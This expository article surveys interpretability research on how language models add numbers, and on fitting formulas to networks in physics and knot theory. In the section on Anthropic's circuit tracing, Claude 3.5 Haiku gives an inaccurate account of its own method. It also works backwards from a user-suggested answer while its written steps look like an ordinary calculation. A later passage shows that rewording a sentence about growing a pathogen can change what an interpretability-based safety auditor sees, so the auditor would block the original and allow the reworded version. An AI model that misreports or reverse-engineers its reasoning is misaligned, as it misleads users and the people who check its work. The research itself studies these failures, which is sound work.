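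That score shows which parts matter but not how they work, so Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single input, such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics and conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent procedure.

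Enough rough rules together can single out an exact answer. Suppose three neurons respond to 226 − 68. One supports every answer from 150 to 180, another every answer from 140 to 165, and a third every answer ending in 8. The right answer, 158, is the only one that all three support.

To check how common such neurons are, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activate each neuron most with the prompts that fit each rule. When they required a 60% overlap, at least one rule fitted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. They drew up the categories of rules by looking at the neurons, so the 91% partly reflects their choice of categories. They acknowledge that human preconceptions may have shaped that choice.

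Their ablations are better evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually reduced accuracy less on other prompts. They then used each prompt's numbers and result to predict which neurons it would need. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

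The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Llama 3 8B had more applicable neurons on the prompts it got wrong than on those it got right, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the errors. The neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the failed prompts, but this difference doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In each model, the internal values for a number $a$ fitted a combination of a straight line and four circles. As $a$ increases, its position moves steadily along the line and goes round the circles once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, respectively. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the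 shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that the models add by rotating around circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, a circle with 100 positions would turn 36 steps and then 59 more, ending at 95. A circle with 10 positions would end at 5, the last digit of the sum, after the same number of steps.

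| Units per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

The small circles protect the answer against noise, as the extra frequencies do in modular addition. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of 2. To see how much this matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's values for the numbers 0 to 99 and tried adding along it. The line fit closely ($R^2=0.997$), but adding along it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

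"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by changing GPT-J's internal values. The model received a sum with the wrong first number, and its values for that number were then replaced with the helix's values for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual values and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The helix worked less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it may not fully describe how the model stores numbers.

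In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fitted each neuron's input with waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With only these neurons working normally, the model still got 80% of the test sums right. Replacing their inputs with the fitted formulas kept roughly three quarters of that performance, which suggests that the model could still do about 60% of the sums. This is a harder test than labelling neurons, because the model has to use the values the formulas produce.

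Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. They expect this step to use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but another possibility is the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in small networks. The helix for the sum explained less of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think this model may use additional methods.

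When GPT-J gave a wrong number as the answer to an addition problem, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final steps of the model's computation. Its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the right answer is 95, the numbers 85 and 105 also score highly. Forgetting a carry in the school method can also give an answer that is 10 too low, such as 85 for 36 + 59. But if forgotten carries caused the errors, they would be concentrated in sums that need a carry, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of that.

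### Two paths to 95 and a report of carrying

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two main parallel paths. One path estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers and gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits. It contains something like an addition-table entry, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and supports answers ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

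If $r$ is the estimate and $u$ the last digit, the combined answer is

$$u+10\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{r-u}{10}\right)=5+10\,\mathrm{round}(8.7)=95.$$

This formula summarizes the result, but the researchers did not find it in the weights. It shows why the model can add without a separate carrying step. The tens digits, 3 and 5, leave open whether the answer is 85 or 95, and the estimate is enough to tell which is right if it is less than 5 off. An estimate of 88 would wrongly give 85. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of exactly 10, as GPT-J often does, though nobody has shown that GPT-J uses the same two paths.

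When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't match the trace. The researchers think the model learns to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, while training adjusts its weights to produce sums directly. If so, the model's reply is very weak evidence of how it adds.

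We usually presume that a person who can explain a method can also use it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference is risky for language models, because a model may use different internal mechanisms to explain a method and to perform the task.

A model's account of its own working can still be accurate. The Anthropic researchers also examined the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes out while solving a problem. When it calculated the square root of 0.64, the trace agreed with the written steps. When it needed the cosine of 23,423 for a larger calculation and the user suggested a final answer, it worked backwards from that answer to a cosine value that would produce it. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation in both cases, but changing the suggested answer changed the result only in the cosine problem. A written account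 of a method is therefore more credible if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the question.

### Evidence from a stand-in network

The evidence against Claude's self-report depends on the trace, which comes from a modified version of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly off for any given input, which makes them easier to label than the original neurons. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and trace how the features affect one another in this replacement model.

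Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes two ways to handle the transcoder's errors. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs unchanged, while a local replacement model adds back the transcoder's error on the prompt being studied. This correction makes the MLP outputs match the original model's on that prompt regardless of what the features do, so the match is not evidence that the features follow the original model's steps.

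A transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs accurately and still misrepresent how the network computes them. Suppose a network computes "$a$ and $b$" in one layer and combines the result with $c$ in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers, so it could compute the final answer directly from the three inputs, skipping the intermediate result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean network with a known algorithm, where a transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The usual penalty for having too many active features can encourage such shortcuts. The paper also has preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

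A transcoder with this fault could make sequential steps in addition look like separate parallel paths, though there is no evidence that this happened for 36 + 59. Anthropic's researchers check their traces by suppressing features and observing whether later features and the answer change as expected. They acknowledge that the traces are incomplete and don't explain why attention picks out particular parts of the input.

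In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested how stable such explanations are when someone rephrases the input. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned disease, but after a change of wording they concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded one.

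One study examined five open models using either transcoders, which approximate the MLPs, or sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream. It compared the 20 most active features for each sentence before and after rephrasing. The worst result came from one layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, where about eight or nine of the 20 remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two remained after another language model rewrote the sentence. This was an extreme case. Averaged over layers, a full rewrite changed more than half of the leading features in only three of the nine combinations of model and replacement network. For GPT-2's transcoder, about 14 of the 20 remained.

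Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on the replacement networks' errors. They used a verifier to prove how far the replacement's output could differ from the original's across a region containing all the internal values that a sentence and its rephrasings produce at a given layer, and everything in between. For the autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the limit was typically below 1 for every entry in the residual stream, which is about as much as rephrasing changes the residual stream. The errors grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth wasn't just because the proofs were cautious.

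Retraining the autoencoder in layer 6 with the verifier's limit as part of the objective reduced the limit by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee continued activity for only two or three of the 20 leading features. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 is probably responsible, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. When the features change, GPT-2's own computation may have changed too, so the change in features is clear evidence against the replacement network only if that computation stayed the same.

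The study shows that agreement on ordinary inputs is too weak a test for a replacement network. It didn't cover arithmetic or Claude, so it gives no error rate for the trace of 36 + 59.

### Months added as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of replacement networks by altering the internal values of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 first and then convert 14 to February. It stores the months on a circle, so it could in principle have moved six places around the circle instead, as small networks do when they add modulo a number.

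They found this by searching for small sets of directions in the residual stream that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month for another with over 95% success. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and the residual stream held the values for the answer. The layer worked similarly for weekdays, hours and plain sums. At the last position, where the model computes the answer, the months formed a circle only several layers later.

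Next, they moved values between different kinds of question. Values from the prompt "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months. This worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Conversely, values from "six months after August" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated sum. One of these two kinds of answer appeared in over 60% of the trials with months. The same experiment helps to locate some of the model's errors. For example, the model gives the wrong month for 20 months after October, but its internal values hold the correct sum, 30. The correct sum was present in 63% of trials with months questions the model had got wrong, so its difficulty in those cases was converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how this conversion works.

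Feucht and colleagues attribute the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. These neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even when the question concerns a seven-day week. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers. The other layers were working normally throughout, so this doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add by themselves.

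The neurons also suggest how the model combines the two numbers. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate readings of its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. For example, one neuron's first reading is high for starting hours that are multiples of 5, and its second is high for additions of 6 or 11 hours, which leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. The identities for adding angles require such products. GPT-J has no gates, so this doesn't explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Even in Llama, the split between the two readings is clear only for months, weekdays and hours. For plain sums, both readings in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers.

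### One mechanism or several

The four accounts rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Account | Main models | Strongest figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Rules fit 91% of the most important neurons | Which wrong answers appear |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Formulas keep about 75% of the performance of selected neurons | How the helix for the sum arises |
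| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No overall percentage, since the evidence is a trace of particular sums | Whether the replacement model follows the original's steps |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 86% accuracy with 28 neurons of one MLP, against 95% with all | How 14 becomes February |

The percentages can't be ranked because they measure different things: how many neurons fit a label, how well formulas replace neurons, and how much can be removed from one layer. The four descriptions overlap considerably. For example, a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, part of a wave with period 10 in the second and fourth, and part of the last-digit path in the third. In all four, the model combines information about the answer's size with information about remainders, and none of them reports finding the method taught in school.

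Nikankin and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about whether this amounts to an algorithm. Different models can't explain the disagreement, because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The models' mistakes don't rule out an algorithm, because Gromov's handwritten network for modular addition follows a single formula and still makes errors when it is too narrow. A better test is whether one formula predicts cases that weren't used to fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers, and it still worked on the remaining 20%. This is evidence that GPT-J stores numbers in a regular structure, but it doesn't test how the model adds them, which is where the two accounts differ most.

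A model may also add by using several methods together. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one of many in the same model. Queloz and Beckmann argue more generally that language models work through parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support, duplicate or outweigh one another. On that view, a model could have a regular mechanism for most sums and special rules that sometimes help and sometimes interfere.

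Later work suggests that the importance of waves varies between models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions in a late layer that largely control the answer to a sum. The 11 directions that best matched waves had only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that a purely periodic account does not apply to every model. However, the test does not fully assess the helix, which also has a straight part, and the difference could come from the way Gemma writes its answers.

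Juan and colleagues also found that Gemma computes later digits in advance. Of the 22 directions, 13 barely affect the next digit. When they replaced the values in those 13 directions with those from another number with the same first digit, such as 92 for 95, the model still wrote the same first digit, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other number.

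## Orbits and knots, where formulas were drawn from networks in science

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to a language model's internal values to understand the model. Scientists also fit formulas to networks, but usually to understand what the training data describes, such as planets or particles. Such a formula can describe the planets accurately but not the network, or the reverse.

### Fit against length

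Programs for symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits given data, often use a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of formulas, keeps the better ones, and makes new ones by changing operations or adding terms. A long enough formula can fit almost any data, so the programs score candidates on length as well as error.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, list eleven candidate formulas from one such search. They trained a network on simulated particles that attract one another with a force proportional to $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between two particles, and then searched for a formula for one of the network's internal values. The table shows six of the candidates. $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other particle, and $m_2$ is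 its mass. Complexity counts the operations, constants and variables, with extra weight for functions such as exponentials.

| Formula | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0148$ | 1 | 1,570 |
| $-7.32\,\Delta y/r$ | 6 | 1,521 |
| $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ | 8 | 914 |
| $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 12 | 160 |
| $(6.07+19.9\,m_2\Delta x-154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 20 | 18.4 |
| $0.162+(5.62+20.3\,m_2\Delta x-153\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 22 | 18.0 |

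The last three formulas describe an inverse-square force, because $\Delta y/r$ gives only the vertical part of the force's direction, which leaves $1/r^2$ for its strength. Cranmer and colleagues compare each formula with the next simpler one and choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. On the full list, the formula with complexity 12 scores highest at 0.44, just ahead of the one with complexity 20 at 0.42. It has the right dependence on distance and mass but omits the smaller horizontal term. With a slightly different scoring rule, the chosen formula would have included that term.

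A formula that fits a network's outputs may not describe its steps, as with the rules that Charton inferred for greatest common divisors. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, shows that a formula can classify the data correctly without even using the same quantity as the network. Each input consisted of four numbers. In one class, both $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ were above 1, and in the other, both were below 1, so either product or their sum is enough to tell the classes apart. A symbolic search on the labelled data returned $x_1x_2$, but the network's output closely followed $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ and had a very low correlation with either product alone.

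### What a neuron encodes

Wetzel found the sum with a method that fits the network's gradients instead of its outputs. Suppose a neuron's value depends on the inputs only through some simple quantity $g$, such as $x_1^2+2x_2^2$. The neuron needn't hold $g$ itself. It may hold a distorted version,

$$f(x)=\phi(g(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is an unknown function of one variable that can be reversed. An ordinary symbolic search for $f$ would have to find $\phi$ as well, which may have no short formula.

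The gradient of a function lists how fast the function changes with each input. If $f=\phi(g)$, then by the chain rule the gradient of $f$ is the gradient of $g$ multiplied by the number $\phi'(g)$, so both point along the same line. At $x_1=x_2=1$, for example, the gradient of $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ is (2, 4). If the neuron computes the cube of this expression, its gradient is (54, 108), which has the same direction. Wetzel therefore computes the neuron's gradient at many data points, rescales each gradient to length 1, and searches for a formula whose rescaled gradients match. For a classifier, he first removes the last step, which squeezes the output between 0 and 1.

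He tested the method on six more classifiers for which he had chosen the rule. By his count, it recovered the exact form of four rules and good approximations of the other two, while a direct symbolic search on the labels found three. In one case the rule was

$$\frac{x_1x_2}{(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2}>1,$$

which has the form of Newton's law of gravity for two masses in a plane. The method returned $x_1x_2-\big((x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2\big)$. Wetzel counts this as an approximation and suspects that the search replaced the division with a simpler expression. But the fraction is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0, so both formulas separate the classes at the same boundary. The labels give the network no reason to prefer the division, and it may really have learned the subtraction.

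Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to hidden layers. They trained networks to recognise whether two measurements of position and velocity came from the same trajectory. The networks were not given the energy, which is useful for this task because it stays constant along a trajectory. For a particle with energy $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2+e^{x+1}$, the search returned $v^2+x^2+e^{x+1.684}$. Doubling the true energy gives $v^2+x^2+e^{x+1.693}$, so the result is correct apart from a small error and a factor of two, which the method can't determine. For motion in a plane around a centre of attraction, the search returned the angular momentum with the sign reversed.

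A neuron can encode energy even if the network doesn't calculate it with the textbook formula. Wetzel calls his interpretations functional rather than mechanistic because they identify the quantity a neuron encodes but not how the earlier layers produce it.

### Newton's law from a network of pairs

Cranmer and colleagues made their network easier to interpret by building it from separate parts that they could describe one at a time. It was a graph network, in which each particle is a node and each pair of particles has a connection. One MLP takes two particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second MLP turns the total into that particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the pairwise forces on it divided by its mass.

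Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages should resemble forces, though they don't have to be forces. Their argument ignores mass and assumes that the second MLP gives the right acceleration for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, the MLP must turn the message into that neighbour's force. With two, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces. A function that preserves sums like this is linear. If a message has the same number of components as the force, it must then be the force vector in different coordinates, perhaps rotated or stretched.

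Their experiments show how much that last condition matters. When messages had 100 components, they were almost unrelated to the true forces. When they had two components for particles in a plane, or three for particles in space, they matched the forces closely. For the $1/r^2$ force in a plane, the 100-component and two-component networks had the same prediction error, 1.6, but the true forces explained 0.4% of the variance in the first network's messages and 99.3% in the second's. Symbolic regression recovered all eight force laws in this comparison from the smaller messages and none from the 100-component messages. With a penalty on large messages, which lets training determine how many components to use, it recovered six of the laws and failed for both simulations of electric charges.

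The structure therefore supplied much of the answer. It fixed in advance that forces act between pairs, that they add up, and that one function describes every pair. In the most successful version, it also fixed the number of components. The symbolic search then received the distance $r$ as a ready-made input and only had to find how the force depends on distance, mass and charge.

Training a network first was necessary in practice. If each of two unknown functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering $10^{18}$ combinations. Once a network has learned the functions separately, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search directly on raw data for six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

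Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the same approach to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then ran symbolic regression on the part that computes the interaction between two bodies. This produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. They also recovered the masses of the bodies, which the network had not been given. Newton's laws of motion were built into the network, so it did not have to learn them from the data.

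### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A transformer has none of this structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would still arrive at Newton's law if it learned to predict orbits well enough. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and fed these to the network as symbols, much as a language model receives words. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

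Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little training on a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already represents the relevant quantities should need few examples. On our own solar system, with the true force supplied at 1% of the points, its predictions elsewhere were poor. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and only the size of the force, and used symbolic regression to summarise the predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance. The correct formula is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. Five samples gave five other formulas, including

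$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big).$$

The first doesn't depend on distance. To check that the test was fair, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained it on the same examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't follow Newton's law. According to the paper's appendix, each sample was a random draw of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned network. The five formulas are therefore unstable surrogates for one set of predictions, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits. A second experiment, which doesn't depend on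 symbolic regression, points the same way. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and different answers for similar states.

They also tested three language models available in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet in its orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training data contained a lot of text about physics.

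All these tests measure what a network does after it receives new examples. They don't show how the original transformer predicted orbits accurately, and it may have done so without computing forces. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied to Vafa and colleagues by changing the training. They first found a fault in how the original network received its data. Neighbouring intervals start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn which positions are close together, and it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the trained embeddings had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit became a cloud of points too blurred to calculate a force that depends on distance.

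Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors.

The third change was to the number of past positions the network could see. The table gives the best $R^2$ that linear probes achieved in predicting each of two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal values.

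| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network given many past positions seems to work like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse to them and continuing along it. The network given only a few seems to work like Newton. Both methods meet the specification for a single planet, but the first predicted more accurately because noise in one position matters less when there are many others.

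The result for the short view is less surprising than it looks. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and only the last needs physics. If a network predicts $r_{t+1}$ accurately from two positions, anyone can get the acceleration by subtracting the straight line from its prediction. A probe could do much the same, so finding the force inside such a network adds little to the fact that its predictions are accurate.

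Liu and colleagues also simplified the task. All their orbits had the same sun, whereas the suns in the original data differed in mass by up to a factor of ten. A network that sees only two positions can't work out the sun's mass, so it could not predict the original orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes find only what researchers already know to look for, and that their network doesn't output Newton's equations. They did not alter the force or ellipse values inside the networks to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

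### A conjecture about knots

In all these experiments, the researchers knew Newton's law, so they could recognise a wrong answer. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, had no such formula when they studied knots. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under such movements.

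The signature $\sigma(K)$ of a knot $K$ is one invariant. To calculate it, one takes a surface whose edge is the knot, records in a symmetric matrix how loops on that surface wind around one another, and subtracts the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones. The result is always even. The knot must pass through itself at least $|\sigma(K)|/2$ times before it comes undone.

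Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, called hyperbolic knots, the space around the knot has a geometry with constant negative curvature. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so its measurements, such as the volume $\mathrm{vol}(K)$, are also invariants. The mathematicians on the team suspected that geometric invariants were related to others such as the signature, but nobody had a formula connecting them.

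They began by training a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. The network did far better than chance, which suggested that a relationship existed. They then used attribution, which measures how strongly the network's error responds to small changes in each input. Three inputs stood out, and a second network that received only these was about as accurate as the first.

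The three numbers describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. A meridian is a loop that goes once around the tube, and a longitude is a loop that goes once along the knot. This surface is flat in the hyperbolic geometry, so it can be unrolled onto a plane, where each loop becomes a straight step. The complex numbers $\mu$ and $\lambda$ give the steps for the meridian and the longitude. By convention $\lambda$ is real, which leaves three real numbers.

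The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

where Re means the real part. Take the invented values $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=1+2i$. Then $\lambda/\mu=4-8i$, and the slope is 4. Geometrically, someone who leaves the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead until they meet it again has travelled one longitude minus four meridians, or $20-4(1+2i)=16-8i$. In the data, the slope was roughly twice the signature, so this knot should have a signature of about 2.

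The team conjectured that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K)+c_2.$$

The inequality is false, although it held for several large collections of knots. The team constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. Twisting strands together shows how it can fail. If three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and are given $q$ full twists, twice the signature changes by about $8q$ and the slope by about $9q$. The difference grows with $q$, but the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants works for every $q$.

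The corrected statement, which they proved, is that there is a constant $c$ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{inj}(K)$ is the injectivity radius, half the length of the shortest loop that can't be shrunk to a point. This excludes the region closest to the knot, where such loops can be arbitrarily short. In the twisted knots, such a loop gets shorter as $q$ grows, so the right-hand side grows and the inequality holds.

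The theorem is proved for all hyperbolic knots, and the proof doesn't depend on the network. The network helped by showing that there was a relationship to find and which measurements to examine. People then defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Whether the network computes the slope remains open, because attribution identifies important inputs but not how the network combines them. Wetzel's method could test this, since the gradient of a neuron that encodes the slope should point along the same line as the slope's own gradient. The theorem also doesn't explain the network's accuracy, because the network predicts a particular signature for each knot, while the theorem only limits how far the signature can be from half the slope, using a bound with an unspecified constant.

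### A formula that only data can test

Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem with no known formula and no prospect of a proof. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses, positions and velocities of that halo and its neighbours. Their data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos.

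They trained a graph network with messages of 100 components and a penalty on large messages. Training reduced the messages to a single useful component. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network then gave this formula for the excess density $\delta_i$ of halo $i$:

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}.$$

$M$ is a halo's mass, $r$ is its position, and the $C$s are constants fitted to the data. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the team designed by hand using the total mass within a fixed radius.

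Like that one, the new formula in effect adds up the mass within a certain radius, though it looks different. The fitted value of $C_7$ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's influence fall off very suddenly with distance. At 1.2 times the distance at which a neighbour's weight has halved, the weight is less than 3% of its full value. Cranmer and colleagues say that it makes physical sense for nearby mass to matter most, but they find other parts of the formula harder to interpret.

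To test whether the formula holds beyond the data used to find it, the researchers removed the densest 20% of halos and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form. They then tested the new network and the new formula on the removed halos.

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

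This is good evidence that the formula captures something about the halos, although both groups come from the same simulation and the formula might not hold in a different one. It is also evidence that the formula doesn't fully describe the network, because otherwise the two would make the same errors on the densest halos. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition also did better than the network it came from, but in that case the right answer for every pair of numbers was already known.
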